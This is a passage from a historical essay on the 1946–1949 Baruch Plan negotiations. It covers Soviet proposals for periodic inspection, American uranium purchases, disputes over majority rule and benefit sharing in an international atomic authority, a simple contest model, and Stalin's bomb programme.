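Later documents show both governments weighing this trade-off. In 1951 the CIA concluded that more thorough inspection would make it harder for the Soviets to conceal things but would expose more American secrets. In a 1959 disarmament proposal, the Soviet Union warned that inspectors might gather information harmful to national security if they arrived before disarmament was complete. In 1963 an American government paper identified the main Soviet worry as military, because access "might yield additional target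 information". These documents, all cited by Coe and Vaynman, are good evidence for the 1950s and 1960s but weaker evidence for 1946, and the 1963 paper gives an American view of Soviet thinking.

Earlier scholars put more weight on domestic politics. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles gives them some support. Soviet leaders had refused intrusive inspection for years but accepted it after deciding that their military was mostly hiding waste and incompetence. Vaynman's later book also looks at domestic politics. According to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, the book argues that uncertainty from leadership changes or social unrest can make arms control possible. There was no such opportunity under Stalin in 1946.

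A Soviet refusal does not prove that Washington would have gone through with the deal. According to Coe and Vaynman's appendix, the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have thought safe for itself, because it was confident that Moscow would say no.

### Moscow accepts the word "inspection"

On 12 October 1946 the physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, an adviser to the Soviet delegation, wrote to Molotov and to Lavrentii Beria, who oversaw the Soviet bomb programme. He complained that the delegation was conducting a "passive defense" and looked weak because it seemed to oppose the whole idea of verification. The historian David Holloway describes the letter and the cables that followed in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*.

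On 28 October Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. Molotov spoke to the General Assembly the next day, and the Americans attacked his proposals for leaving out control. On 7 November Molotov asked Stalin to approve an addition to his proposals that would include permanent international control in the Security Council system, with "special inspection bodies".

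Stalin agreed two days later. His only comment was that inspectors for general arms reductions should be separate from those for atomic energy, because the former's work would be temporary and atomic control would be permanent. In late November he approved revised wording, and in early December he accepted an American draft resolution as a basis for agreement. The General Assembly's resolution of 14 December included most of Molotov's wording.

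Within two months the Soviet Union had moved from a ban enforced by each country's own laws to permanent international inspection. But Molotov's stated reason for the change was that the Americans were scoring points. Neither he nor Stalin discussed in these cables where inspectors could go. Holloway thinks the two men wanted a coherent alternative to the Baruch Plan, whether or not they believed an agreement was possible or desirable.

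### The Soviet proposals of June 1947

Gromyko supplied details on 11 June 1947. He proposed an International Control Commission with the same member countries as the UN Atomic Energy Commission and its own international staff. Countries would keep their mines and plants. According to the text that Goldschmidt reproduces, the inspectors could:

- enter any facility for mining, producing or storing atomic materials;
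- weigh, measure and analyse the materials, and check stocks and accounts;
- demand data and explanations from governments;
- carry out special investigations if they suspected a violation;
- recommend action against violators to the Security Council.

The inspectors would visit "periodically", at varying intervals. The Soviet delegate ruled out continuous inspection on the grounds that it would turn into supervision and management. The new body could also research peaceful uses of atomic energy, but not weapons.

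The day after Gromyko spoke, Goldschmidt wrote to colleagues in Paris that the chance of agreement had risen from one in ten thousand to perhaps one in fifty. The Soviets, he said, were offering to lift the iron curtain far enough for periodic visits if the Americans ended their nuclear secrecy. But the Soviets still insisted that the ban on atomic weapons take effect before governments concluded the agreement on control.

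Forty years later, Goldschmidt thought the Soviet proposals closely resembled the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Under that treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their civilian plants. It too leaves the plants in national hands, relies on periodic inspection and protects the right to peaceful research. The Soviet proposals were stricter in one respect, because they covered uranium mines. Western producers later had mines exempted to protect their commercial secrets.

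### What periodic inspection would have missed

The Commission rejected the Soviet proposals on 5 April 1948, by nine votes to two, after only a few meetings on them. Experts from Britain, Canada, China and France, including Goldschmidt, had objected in a joint statement that the scheme would not prevent countries from diverting material, had no effective means of finding secret plants, and did not provide for prompt enforcement.

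The risk of diversion was greatest at separation and extraction plants. A manager could remove material between visits, and the next inspector might not notice if the material balance was uncertain. The Commission had therefore wanted the Authority to run those plants.

The inspectors could investigate a suspected secret plant, but the proposals gave them no general right to survey the country for such plants. They would have depended on informers, foreign intelligence or discrepancies in the accounts of declared plants. Iraq later showed how serious this gap was. It had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspection of its declared sites, yet before the 1991 Gulf War it hid the extent of its nuclear programme from the United States, as Coe and Vaynman note.

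If inspectors found a violation, they could only have made recommendations to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The inspection system would not have existed until the United States had given up its bombs.

Goldschmidt came to regret the rejection. The experts had called it "completely unrealistic" to expect countries to renounce the bomb without assurance that nobody else could make one. By 1986, he pointed out, 127 countries without nuclear weapons had done so by joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He admitted that the Politburo may have made the offer knowing that its condition on disarmament would get it rejected. He also doubted that anyone could have completed a treaty before the Soviet test of 1949, but thought serious talks might have led to an early limit on the two arsenals.

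His comparison overlooks that the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not require the United States or the Soviet Union to disarm first, so a country that cheated would still have faced nuclear powers. The 1947 negotiations aimed at a world with no bombs, where a country that cheated successfully could have become the only nuclear power, so the majority was right to want stronger inspection. Goldschmidt's case is better as an argument about negotiation, since the majority could have used the Soviet text as a starting point and asked for more.

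### American secrecy and the uranium purchases

The United States asked other countries to open their territory but guarded its own secrets closely. Guidance for the American officers on the UN's Military Staff Committee, published by the US State Department, required that the question of controls be satisfactorily resolved before any disclosure. In the summer of 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which according to Goldschmidt cut the country off from the rest of the world in atomic energy. Even Britain lost its wartime collaboration with the United States, and in January 1947 it secretly decided to make its own bomb.

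The United States was also secretly trying to buy up the world's uranium. In June 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill had set up the Combined Development Trust, with Groves as chairman, to acquire uranium and thorium outside American and British territory. The Trust secured the Belgian Congo's ore, and the United States made an agreement with Brazil for sands containing thorium. Sweden refused to sell but promised to control its exports. In December 1945 Groves told the Secretary of War that the Trust's member countries controlled about 97 per cent of the world's uranium output.

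The purchases gave the American programme the ore it needed and kept that ore from other countries. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, reproduced on Atomic Archive, acknowledged that the United States shared part of its monopoly, including the supply of raw materials, with Britain and Canada, but the governments kept the Trust itself secret. In the spring of 1946, as Baruch prepared his plan, British and American officials were arguing over how to divide the ore. The US State Department's *Foreign policy aspects of United States development of atomic energy* lists their papers on allocation, along with telegrams to and from the American ambassador in Belgium.

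The buying campaign made the proposed survey of Soviet uranium more sensitive. If the Authority had reported that the Soviet Union was short of ore, Washington would have learned that its effort to corner the supply was working, and would have had less reason to give up its bombs. Moscow may have known about the campaign. In 1947 the British diplomat Donald Maclean, a Soviet agent, became joint secretary of the committee that oversaw the Trust.

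## Shared benefits in an authority where the Soviet Union could be outvoted

Lilienthal's consultants asked countries to hand over their uranium and admit surveyors. In return, every member would gain both safety and a share in the peaceful uses of atomic energy. How much this share was worth to Moscow depended on the value of those uses and on who would divide them up.

### What was on offer

The Authority could provide four kinds of benefit, which differed in how soon they would arrive and how much a country would depend on the Authority to keep them.

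| Benefit | Use | When, as people expected in 1946 | What a country would need from the Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radioactive tracers | Medicine, biology, chemistry | At once, as a by-product of existing reactors | Regular supplies, since many tracers decay within days or weeks |
| Small research reactors | Science, training, making tracers | Soon | A licence and a little fuel |
| Licensed power reactors | Electricity | After several years | An approved design and a continuing lease on fuel |
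| Heat from the Authority's own plutonium reactors | Heating or electricity | As the Authority built new plants | A decision to put a plant on its territory |

The consultants took their view of these benefits from an unpublished 1945 report by four physicists, Arthur Compton, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Oppenheimer. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which Oppenheimer also helped write, called it a "balanced and restrained" appraisal. The four physicists expected research to matter more than atomic power. They would not have been surprised if the greatest benefit was a treatment for cancer or a better understanding of living things.

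The consultants were more reserved about atomic power. They saw no serious limit in the supply or cost of the fuel, and thought that working reactors could show what atomic power was good for within a few years. But they expected that fitting it into the economy would take much longer, and that it would supplement coal and oil rather than compete with them. They saw no scientific basis for atomic cars or aircraft, and dismissed a prediction, attributed to a high official, that people would soon get atomic energy from common materials such as clay. They conceded that some of the hopes they took seriously "may prove illusory".

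In September 1946 the American delegation gave the Commission an estimate of the cost of atomic power, prepared under Charles Thomas, one of the five consultants. An atomic power station of 75,000 kilowatts would cost about $25 million to build, compared with $10 million for one that burned coal. Its electricity would cost about 0.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 0.65 cents from coal at $7 a ton. Electricity from the two would cost the same if coal were $10 a ton.

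On these figures, atomic power was worth little to a country with cheap coal and a good deal to one that had to transport fuel long distances. The United States, with a smaller population, generated about five times as much electricity as the Soviet Union in 1946, and German occupation had wrecked many Soviet mines and power stations. The Soviet Union therefore had more reason to want a new source of power, but also more to lose if other countries decided how much it could have.

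Tracers were easier to share and did not require a treaty. Oak Ridge began sending them to American laboratories in August 1946, and the United States made its first shipment abroad, to Australia, in September 1947. This was the simplest form of benefit sharing, because the recipients got a product of the reactors but no say in running them. Since countries could get tracers without a treaty, this most immediate benefit was a weak reason to accept the Authority.

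### Who would divide the benefits

The consultants wanted the Authority's charter to set financial policies under which contributions and benefits would be "justly apportioned", according to the summary reproduced by Atomic Archive. They did not define a just share. They also left open whether the Authority should be a UN commission, a corporation or something else, and how it should answer to member governments. They wrote that negotiators would have to work out these arrangements with "extraordinary care and ingenuity".

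The Authority would decide which uranium deposits to mine, what to pay for the ore, where to build its plants, how much fuel to make, which reactor designs to license and who could lease fuel. Each decision would enrich some countries more than others. To keep a strategic balance, the Authority would also place some plants outside the countries that most needed power.

Baruch had ruled out a veto in the Authority, so a majority of its governing board would presumably make these decisions. If the board had the same twelve members as the Commission in 1946, with one vote each, a decision would need seven votes. Moscow could count on two, its own and Poland's. Requiring a two-thirds majority, or eight votes, would not have helped it much, because blocking a decision would still have taken five votes.

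If every great power had held a veto, Washington could have blocked a power plant in the Urals and Moscow could have blocked one in Ohio, so the Authority might have built nothing. The obvious alternative was to set each country's share of the benefits in the treaty, so that the Authority's board could not later outvote a country on it. The Commission's majority eventually proposed something similar, but by then the Soviet Union had rejected international ownership.

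### Gromyko's objection

When the Security Council took up the Commission's report in February 1947, Gromyko spoke mostly about the ban on atomic weapons and the veto. The UN Security Council's *106th meeting* (1947) records only two remarks by him about who would run the industry. He said the proposals came from a wish to secure one country's monopoly of atomic production, and he objected to giving the Authority the right "to possess and manage" atomic plants. He also repeated that the control body could decide by majority vote in appropriate cases.

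The American delegate, Warren Austin, replied that the two sides now seemed to agree on punishing violators. He thought the remaining dispute was largely about whether the treaty could legally provide for enforcement outside the Security Council. He did not address ownership. Gromyko returned to it on 5 March, telling the Council that he wanted to raise "important questions of substance" (Gromyko, 1947, *Statement by the Soviet Representative on the Security Council*).

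According to the press report *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*, he argued that unlimited control by an international authority would mean unlimited interference in a country's internal affairs. If governments took international management to its logical conclusion, they would split the profits according to how many shares each held. The Soviet Union could not let a control authority interfere in a state's economic life. It knew that the majority in such a body might make one-sided decisions, and that the Soviet people could not count on the majority's goodwill.

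The remark about shares was a jibe, but the consultants had suggested that the Authority might be an international corporation. By June 1948 Gromyko had made the comparison harsher. In the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948), he called the Authority "a sort of international trust" that American financial and industrial monopolies would control as they saw fit.

This was unfair to the plan, which gave American companies no part in running the Authority. Gromyko's objection to majority rule was stronger. He had agreed that a majority could send inspectors to a plant, but inspectors check whether a country is obeying rules it has accepted. When countries disagree about where to build a power station, there may be no rule to apply. A government can therefore reasonably accept majority rule for inspections and refuse it for power stations.

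His objection also resembled the argument that John Hancock, on the American side, made against international ownership of mines. The Soviet government planned its whole economy centrally, so a foreign board with final authority over power plants would have been at least as unwelcome to it as to an American mining company.

Probably little of the Soviet economy was at stake in 1947, because the country had no atomic power stations and the Authority would have had no say over coal, oil or dams. Gromyko's fear made sense only if atomic power was going to become important, and the offer's appeal depended on that too. A promise of abundant power was worth little to Moscow if a hostile majority could withhold it, and the more the Soviet economy depended on leased fuel, the more damage the majority could do by ending the lease.

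### Blackett's case that Moscow would pay more

Patrick Blackett, a British physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1948, was the most prominent Western critic to take this objection seriously. He had sat on the committee that advised the British government on atomic energy and had opposed a British bomb. In *Military and Political Consequences of Atomic Energy*, published in October 1948, he argued that the Baruch Plan would require the Soviet Union to sacrifice more than the United States.

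Part of his argument was economic. The United States already had plenty of power, so it could accept limits on atomic energy for many years without much hardship. The Soviet Union was short of power and trying to industrialise quickly, so the same limits would hold it back. A board on which the United States could expect a majority would set the limits, and it might keep Soviet plants few and small in the name of strategic balance.

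The other part was military. Inspection would end Soviet secrecy while the United States still had atomic bombs. Blackett also believed that people had exaggerated what these bombs could do, and that the few in existence could not defeat the Soviet Union, whose real defences were its army and its size. On this view, the United States was offering to give up, at some later date, a weapon less decisive than Americans supposed.

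American reviewers were hostile. The sociologist Edward Shils answered Blackett in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* with *Blackett's Apologia for the Soviet Position*. The physicist I. I. Rabi attacked the military argument in *The Atlantic* in *Playing Down the Bomb*. If the bomb was as powerful as Rabi thought, the United States was offering to give up a great deal, and Blackett had misjudged what each side stood to gain and lose.

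Blackett's two arguments are also hard to reconcile. If a few bombs could do little harm to the Soviet Union, then a map of its factories would not have exposed it to much danger either. He could correctly answer that accurate target information would make a small stock of bombs more useful, but he would then have to concede that the bomb had value and that giving it up would be a real sacrifice.

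The economic argument depends on how soon atomic power would become economically important. Thomas's estimate suggested that it would be more expensive than coal in most places for some time, and he was right. The Soviet Union opened a small atomic power station at Obninsk in 1954, but atomic energy still supplied less than 1 per cent of its electricity in 1970. A strict limit on Soviet reactors would have cost the economy almost nothing for a generation. But nobody could be sure of this in 1948, and a treaty with no end date would also have applied in later decades.

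Blackett was right that the same rule can burden a poorer country more. But comparing the burdens on the two countries does not show that Moscow should have refused. To show that, he had to compare the plan with having no plan, which would leave the Soviet Union free to build any reactor it liked but make it pay for an arms race against a richer rival. His figures on power could not settle that comparison, because it depended mainly on how much Moscow valued having its own bomb.

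### Quotas for atomic plants

In its second report, adopted in September 1947, the Commission's majority responded to the complaint that the Authority could deprive a country of atomic power. The report proposed to put quotas in the treaty. Governments would agree in advance how to divide production plants and fuel stocks among countries, and the Authority would only carry out the division. The Authority would also make no more fuel than actual peaceful uses required.

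Quotas would have protected a minority better than a promise of fair treatment, because a majority on the board could not have voted to close a Soviet plant that the treaty guaranteed. But governments would still have had to agree on the numbers, which depended heavily on the principle they chose. Quotas proportional to existing electricity generation would have given the United States about five times as much atomic power as the Soviet Union. Quotas based on population would have given the Soviet Union slightly more than the United States. Quotas meant to preserve a strategic balance would have tended to give the main rivals equal shares, whatever their needs, and would have left most other countries with nothing.

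The limit on fuel was also a problem for Moscow. A country that wanted to industrialise might want to build reactors ahead of demand, but the treaty would allow fuel only for uses that already existed or that others accepted as real. The board would have to judge which uses qualified, and its majority could outvote the Soviet Union.

Soviet officials privately discussed quotas for atomic production in November 1948. The *Draft Directive on the Establishment of a Quota System for Atomic Production* (1948) comes from Stalin's personal papers, according to the Wilson Center, and has "approved" handwritten on it. It told the Soviet delegation not to refuse to discuss quotas, but to treat the talks as exploratory, find out what the other powers wanted and commit the Soviet Union to nothing.

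The directive gave three reasons for rejecting quotas themselves:

- They would do nothing about the military use of atomic energy, so they made no sense before a ban on atomic weapons.
- They would give the British and Americans grounds to demand an international control body, which would become their "tool" against the Soviet Union.
- They would not get rid of the plan for an Authority with ownership rights.

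The point about a control body is sound, if limited. A quota can't be enforced unless somebody counts what each country has, so a government that accepted quotas would find it hard to refuse inspectors. The directive also called it a mistake to think that quotas could be used against international ownership. This suggests that somebody on the Soviet side had proposed using them that way, perhaps hoping that countries could keep their own plants if they accepted limits on them.

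The directive is better evidence of Soviet thinking than Gromyko's speeches because it was not meant for the public. It shows that Soviet distrust of an Anglo-American majority was real. But it does not mention how much power the Soviet economy needed, or tell the delegates to seek a larger quota or a guaranteed supply of fuel. If Moscow had cared mainly about its share of the benefits, this would have been the time to bargain over it. The officials who drafted the directive cared about the American bombs and about who would control the international authority.

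### Forty votes to six

In June 1948, the Soviet Union vetoed the majority plan in the UN Security Council. The United States and its supporters also wanted to suspend the Commission's work. Dmitri Manuilsky, who spoke for Soviet Ukraine, told the Council that the suspension would wreck the General Assembly's earlier resolutions against atomic weapons. The Assembly voted on the plan in Paris on 4 November. No country had a veto there, but the Assembly could only make recommendations.

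The Soviet Union had meanwhile stopped insisting that the ban on atomic weapons come before the treaty on control. It now proposed that governments sign both at once and bring them into force on the same day. Manuilsky said that this removed one of the basic disagreements of the past two and a half years. On paper it did, but for the details of control he referred the Assembly to the proposals of June 1947, which the majority had already rejected as too weak.

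Delegates on the Soviet side returned to Gromyko's economic objection. Manuilsky asked whether countries that accepted the Baruch Plan could stay economically independent, and compared them to territories occupied in wartime. Ristić, the Yugoslav delegate, said that the United States would choose the members of the Authority, and that the Authority's control of uranium from the mine onwards would let it interfere in every nation's economic life. He called the majority an "automatic mechanism" that ruled in the guise of democracy. Yugoslavia had broken with Moscow that summer, so Ristić was not simply following Soviet orders.

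The United Nations' *157th plenary meeting* (1948) records that the Assembly rejected the Soviet draft by 40 votes to 6, with 5 abstentions, and adopted the majority's resolution by 40 to 6, with 4 abstentions. Three of the six votes for the Soviet draft came from the Soviet Union and two of its republics, Ukraine and Byelorussia, which had their own seats. The only other governments to support it were those of Poland, Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia.

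Manuilsky objected to measuring support by the number of countries. He said that the minority represented more than 250 million people in eastern Europe, as many as the United States and Latin America together. A small country had the same vote as the Soviet Union, but the Soviet draft would still have failed if votes had been weighted by population. China, then still under Chiang Kai-shek's government, voted against the draft and had about twice as many people as the entire minority.

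Another vote that afternoon suggests the majority was less automatic than Ristić claimed. The United States opposed the first paragraph of an amendment proposed by India, but Australia, Belgium and China voted for it, and Britain and France were among 26 countries that abstained. The paragraph failed by 15 votes to 9, with four of the votes against coming from the Soviet side. Governments friendly to the United States were willing to differ from it on a lesser matter. But the Soviet Union had to plan for disputes that the United States considered vital, and no country outside eastern Europe had sided with the Soviets in the votes on the two main drafts.

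The resolution approved the majority's plan as the necessary basis for control and asked the six permanent members of the Commission to consult on whether they could still agree. Manuilsky complained that they would not have to report for a year, which would give the United States time to make more bombs. The time was just as useful to the Soviet Union, which was developing its own bomb. The six governments approved the United Nations' *Interim Report on the Consultations of the Six Permanent Members* (1949) on 24 October 1949, eight weeks after the Soviet test.

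### A contest over benefits and control

A simple model can show how much sharing benefits might calm a rivalry like this one. Its numbers are invented and do not estimate what either government wanted. Two equally strong rivals compete for a prize with two parts. They can divide the benefits, *B*, such as electricity and medicine, but the winner takes all of the control, *P*, such as the power to threaten others or decide who gets fuel.

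Suppose both sides know that the winner will give the loser a share *s* of the benefits. The winner then has (1 − *s*)*B* + *P* and the loser has *sB*. The gap between winning and losing is

*G* = (1 − 2*s*)*B* + *P*

Each side chooses how much effort to spend. In the standard contest devised by the economist Gordon Tullock, a side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. If one side spends *x* and the other *y*, the first side can expect

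*sB* + *G* × *x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*

One more unit of effort lowers a side's payoff by 1 and raises its chance of winning by *y*/(*x* + *y*)². The side keeps adding effort until the gain, *Gy*/(*x* + *y*)², has fallen to 1. Since the rivals are equal, they make the same effort, so the condition becomes *G*/(4*x*) = 1, and each side's effort equals a quarter of the gap.

If the benefits are worth 40 and control is worth 60, the results are as follows.

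| Share of benefits for the loser | Winner gets | Loser gets | Gap | Effort by each side | What each side can expect, after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 100 | 25 | 25 |
| A quarter | 90 | 10 | 80 | 20 | 30 |
| Half | 80 | 20 | 60 | 15 | 35 |

Equal sharing lowers each side's effort from 25 to 15 and leaves both better off. It can't lower effort further because the remaining gap of 60 between winning and losing is all control. The winner could promise the loser more than half of the benefits, but few rivals would believe that promise. If the benefits were worth 80 and control only 20, equal sharing would cut effort from 25 to 5. Sharing therefore reduces effort more when more of the prize can be shared, and in 1946 the bomb mattered far more to both governments than tracers or expensive electricity.

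Each side also has to believe that the winner will keep its promise to share. If each sees only an even chance that the winner will hand over half of the benefits, the loser's expected share is a quarter, and effort falls only to 20 instead of 15. Gromyko's complaint about the majority was of this kind, since whoever controlled the Authority could also decide whether to keep its promises about fuel.

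The Authority was meant to remove *P* from the contest by giving control of it to a body that belonged to everyone. In the model, this power sharing would have worked if both sides had expected an equal say. Moscow expected to be outvoted, so Soviet officials saw the Authority as a way for the Americans to win all of *P* without further effort.

The model assumes equal rivals, but the United States had a long head start. Suppose that each unit of the leader's effort counts for three of the other side's. Both sides still put in the same effort, now three-sixteenths of the gap, and the leader wins three times out of four. With no sharing, the leader can expect about 56 after subtracting its effort, and the other side about 6. With equal sharing, they can expect about 54 and 24. Sharing still reduces the race, but promising it leaves the leader slightly worse off, because the leader will probably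 win and have to share.

The leader's calculation changes if the race is dangerous. In the basic model, effort is a loss only to the side that makes it, but an arms race can also lead to accidents or a war that would harm both. If each unit of effort by either side also did more than half a unit of damage to each of them, the leader in this example would gain from equal sharing. An American who expected an atomic war therefore had a better reason to share than one who considered only the effort the race would take.

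The United States built the first atomic bomb in 1945, but the Soviet Union could still get most of what it wanted by building the second, so it is also misleading to describe the race as having a single winner. The Soviet Union kept working on its own bomb, and no share of the benefits offered in 1946 would have replaced it.

Finally, benefits and control were not as separate as *B* and *P*, because a reactor that makes electricity or tracers also makes plutonium. Governments later shared reactors without an Authority to lease the fuel and restrict the designs. In the 1950s, Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water for it, both for peaceful purposes. India used plutonium from that reactor in its first nuclear explosion, in 1974.

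## Why Stalin refused and whether another offer could have succeeded

Soviet delegates objected to the Baruch Plan's order of steps, its ban on the veto, its inspectors and its majority rule. An American offer that met these objections could still have failed if Stalin was determined to have his own bomb. Historians have also argued that no rival could have accepted the American terms, that neither government would have given up the bomb, and that quarrels over Europe and Iran had destroyed the trust an agreement needed. All four explanations could be partly true, but they lead to different conclusions about whether a better offer would have helped.

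### The Soviet bomb programme

Soviet work on an atomic bomb began well before Hiroshima. Stalin's war cabinet, the State Defense Committee, told the Academy of Sciences in *On the Organization of Work on Uranium* (1942) to resume research on fission and report by April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb was possible. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who took charge, pleaded with Beria for more support, according to the Digital Archive. The historian David Holloway estimates in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that the project had about 1,000 people or fewer in early 1945.

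Soviet spies made up for some of this. A British report concluding that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941, though Beria suspected a trap. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, later passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Kurchatov also learned from the spies which methods to try. In a memorandum quoted by the Russian news agency TASS, he wrote that the choice of porous barriers to separate uranium isotopes had surprised Soviet scientists, whose early research had dealt only with centrifuges.

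On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin turned this small project into a crash programme. He signed an edict of the State Defense Committee (1945) that put a special committee under Beria in charge of everything from uranium prospecting to making a bomb. In the same edict, he ordered Beria to organise more spying on foreign atomic work. The programme continued during the negotiations.

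| Date | Negotiations | Soviet bomb programme |
|---|---|---|
| January 1946 | On the 24th, the General Assembly creates the Commission | On the 25th, Stalin tells Kurchatov to work on a large scale |
| June 1946 | On the 19th, Gromyko proposes a ban on atomic weapons | On the 21st, Stalin's government sets dates for testing the first bombs |
| December 1946 | The Commission adopts its report by ten votes to none | The first Soviet reactor starts up |
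| June 1948 | The Soviet Union vetoes the majority plan | The first reactor built to produce plutonium starts up |
| August 1949 | The six permanent members of the Commission are still consulting | The Soviet Union tests its first bomb |

Stalin met Kurchatov in January 1946. In *Notes on the discussion*, Kurchatov (1946) recorded that Stalin wanted the atomic work done quickly and "on a Russian scale", without looking for cheap ways to do it. Stalin also said that the state could afford country houses and cars for several thousand people, although the war had left much of the country in ruins.

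The order of 21 June was more specific. *Soviet Council of Ministers Resolution, No. 1286-525* (1946), which refers to the bombs as "jet engines", required designers to have a plutonium bomb ready for testing by 1 January 1948 and a uranium bomb by 1 June. On the same day, Soviet newspapers printed most of Gromyko's speech calling for a ban. They had not yet told their readers what Baruch's plan contained, according to the American dispatch *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State* (1946).

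By 1951, according to official figures that Holloway cites, more than 600,000 people were working on the Soviet programme, about 200,000 of them mining uranium in eastern Europe. Vladislav Zubok, a historian of Soviet foreign policy, estimates that the programme cost more than the American one even in absolute terms.

These orders prove that Stalin wanted a bomb if there was no treaty, but not that he would have refused every treaty. A government that hoped for a treaty would still have prepared for the talks to fail, and the United States also kept making bombs while it negotiated. But the date when Stalin expected to test a bomb must have affected how he saw the American offer. In June 1946 he expected a test within about eighteen months, whereas Groves thought the stages of the American plan would take at least five years. The test came twenty months later than Stalin expected, but he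 had to judge the offer by what he expected at the time.

### What the bomb was worth to Stalin

Holloway says Stalin expected another war only in twenty or thirty years, after Germany and Japan had recovered, and wanted the Soviet Union to have modern weapons by then. In 1946 Stalin told the journalist Alexander Werth that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves. The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants had hoped that fear of an atomic arms race would make governments accept an Authority, but Stalin seems to have felt little of that fear. In Holloway's account, he wanted to build a bomb as fast as possible and, until he had one, to stop the Americans from gaining anything from theirs.

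Radchenko (2017), in *Bullies*, puts more weight on prestige. In his view, Stalin doubted that atomic bombs decided wars but resented the status they gave the United States over the Soviet Union. At a conference of foreign ministers in London in September 1945, Byrnes remarked that a vote on the Dodecanese islands would set four powers against one. Stalin took this as an attempt to isolate him and told Molotov to make no concessions. Given that reaction, he was unlikely to accept an Authority in which his country could expect to be outvoted on decisions about its own reactors.

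The ban Gromyko proposed would have made the two countries formally equal, but the Americans would still have known how to build bombs. If Stalin wanted equality that Washington could not undo, he needed his own bomb, or at least the plants and experience to make one.

Gromyko supported this reading about forty years later. He was "certain that Stalin would not have given up the creation of" a Soviet bomb, and added that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. The Wilson Center takes the remark from a 2009 book by Gromyko's son Anatolii. Gromyko's opinion deserves considerable weight because he knew Stalin and had conducted the negotiations. But he was describing another man's intentions long after the arms race had made the outcome look inevitable, and he did not mention Stalin ever telling him so. It is also unclear from his remark about Truman whether Stalin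 refused because he wanted a bomb in any case or because he was sure that the Americans would keep theirs.

### American terms and American reluctance

Three historians of American policy criticised Washington. Barton Bernstein argued in *The Quest for Security* (1974) that neither government was ready to take the risks the other required for an agreement. Gregg Herken, in *The Winning Weapon* (1980), described officials who expected the atomic monopoly to last and bring diplomatic gains. Larry Gerber, in *The Baruch Plan and the Origins of the Cold War* (1982), saw the plan as part of a wider effort to build a world order on American lines, which the Soviet Union had little reason to join.

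Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko go further in *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* (2008), arguing that the plan "was never meant to be a serious proposal" that Moscow might accept (quoted in Bischof's 2010 review, *The Nuclear Age*). They trace this to American politics. After the news of the Soviet spy ring in Canada, it would have been "political suicide" for a president to propose trusting Moscow with atomic secrets, according to Times Higher Education's 2009 review of the book.

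Zaidi and Dafoe report that Truman chose Baruch largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Many officials saw little harm in failure because they were sure that the United States could stay ahead. As late as 1948, Groves compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to a car. People in wartime Washington joked that the Russians could not deliver an atomic bomb in a suitcase because they did not know how to make a suitcase.

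Still, "never meant" is too strong for the whole government. The consultants and Acheson meant their proposal seriously, and Baruch kept most of it. Late in the talks, on 20 November 1946, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Dekanozov (1946), cabled Stalin that Ambassador Smith had mentioned Truman's interest in atomic control and asked for a meeting. One remark by an ambassador is weak evidence, but it suggests that the government wanted more than a Soviet refusal.

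The American terms explain why Moscow rejected this plan, but not why it never proposed a system that could find a hidden plant or tried to bargain over quotas in 1948. A government that objected only to the terms would probably have done both.

According to the Times Higher Education review, Craig and Radchenko think the bomb itself was the greatest obstacle, because neither state could accept even a 1 per cent chance that the other would cheat. This is a very demanding standard. In the invented example used earlier for the commitment problem, Washington valued the completed plan at 100, no deal at 60 and being cheated at −100, and needed to be 80 per cent sure of Moscow. For it to need 99 per cent, the value of being cheated would have to fall to −3,900:

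(60 + 3,900) / (100 + 3,900) = 0.99

That kind of loss was more plausible in the 1950s, when a few hydrogen bombs could destroy a country's largest cities, than in 1946, when a cheat would have started with a handful of much smaller bombs and few aircraft that could carry them to America. American officials still wanted a high degree of certainty from a deal, and their confidence in the monopoly may have mattered as much as their fear of cheating. The better they expected to do without a deal, the more certainty they would have needed to accept one.

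### Europe, Iran and the timing of mistrust

By the time Baruch spoke, the two governments had quarrelled over Poland, Romania, Bulgaria, Germany and Iran. Zubok adds that Truman's decision in 1945 to cut off wartime aid to the Soviet Union may have strengthened those in Moscow who preferred to act alone. Radchenko thinks that each side recognised at Yalta in February 1945 that the other had legitimate interests, and that both stopped doing so after Hiroshima.

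These quarrels explain the change in American policy better than they explain Stalin's policy. Truman offered talks on international control in November 1945, before the Soviet Union kept troops in Iran past the agreed deadline and before the public knew about the spy ring. By the summer of 1946 his administration was much less willing to compromise. But Stalin had ordered the crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, before the London conference and months before the crisis in Iran. Better relations over Europe might have kept the American offer open for longer, but the Soviet programme would already have been under way.

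Byrnes's success in Moscow in December 1945 does not show that Stalin was more open to international control then. According to Bischof's summary, Craig and Radchenko found that Stalin had listened to Maxim Litvinov, a more moderate diplomat, and decided to appear cooperative in a forum where he could use his veto. Holloway notes that between Hiroshima and June 1946 the two governments agreed to set up the Commission but never discussed with each other what the bomb meant for them.

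### What the archives can prove

Bernstein, Herken and Gerber wrote before the Soviet archives opened. They could trace debates in Washington through memoranda and minutes, but they had little more than speeches and newspapers from Moscow. This may be one reason their accounts focus on American choices.

Holloway had started from the same position, relying on official statements and vague military writing. In the late 1980s he interviewed Soviet bomb scientists, and he twice visited Sarov, the Soviet equivalent of Los Alamos. His *Stalin and the Bomb* appeared in 1994, before most of the documents were released. He told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that the documents would change some things in the book but not the basic story. Craig and Radchenko used a large published collection of Russian documents on the bomb project. The cables between Stalin and Molotov, from Stalin's papers, became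 available only in 2020.

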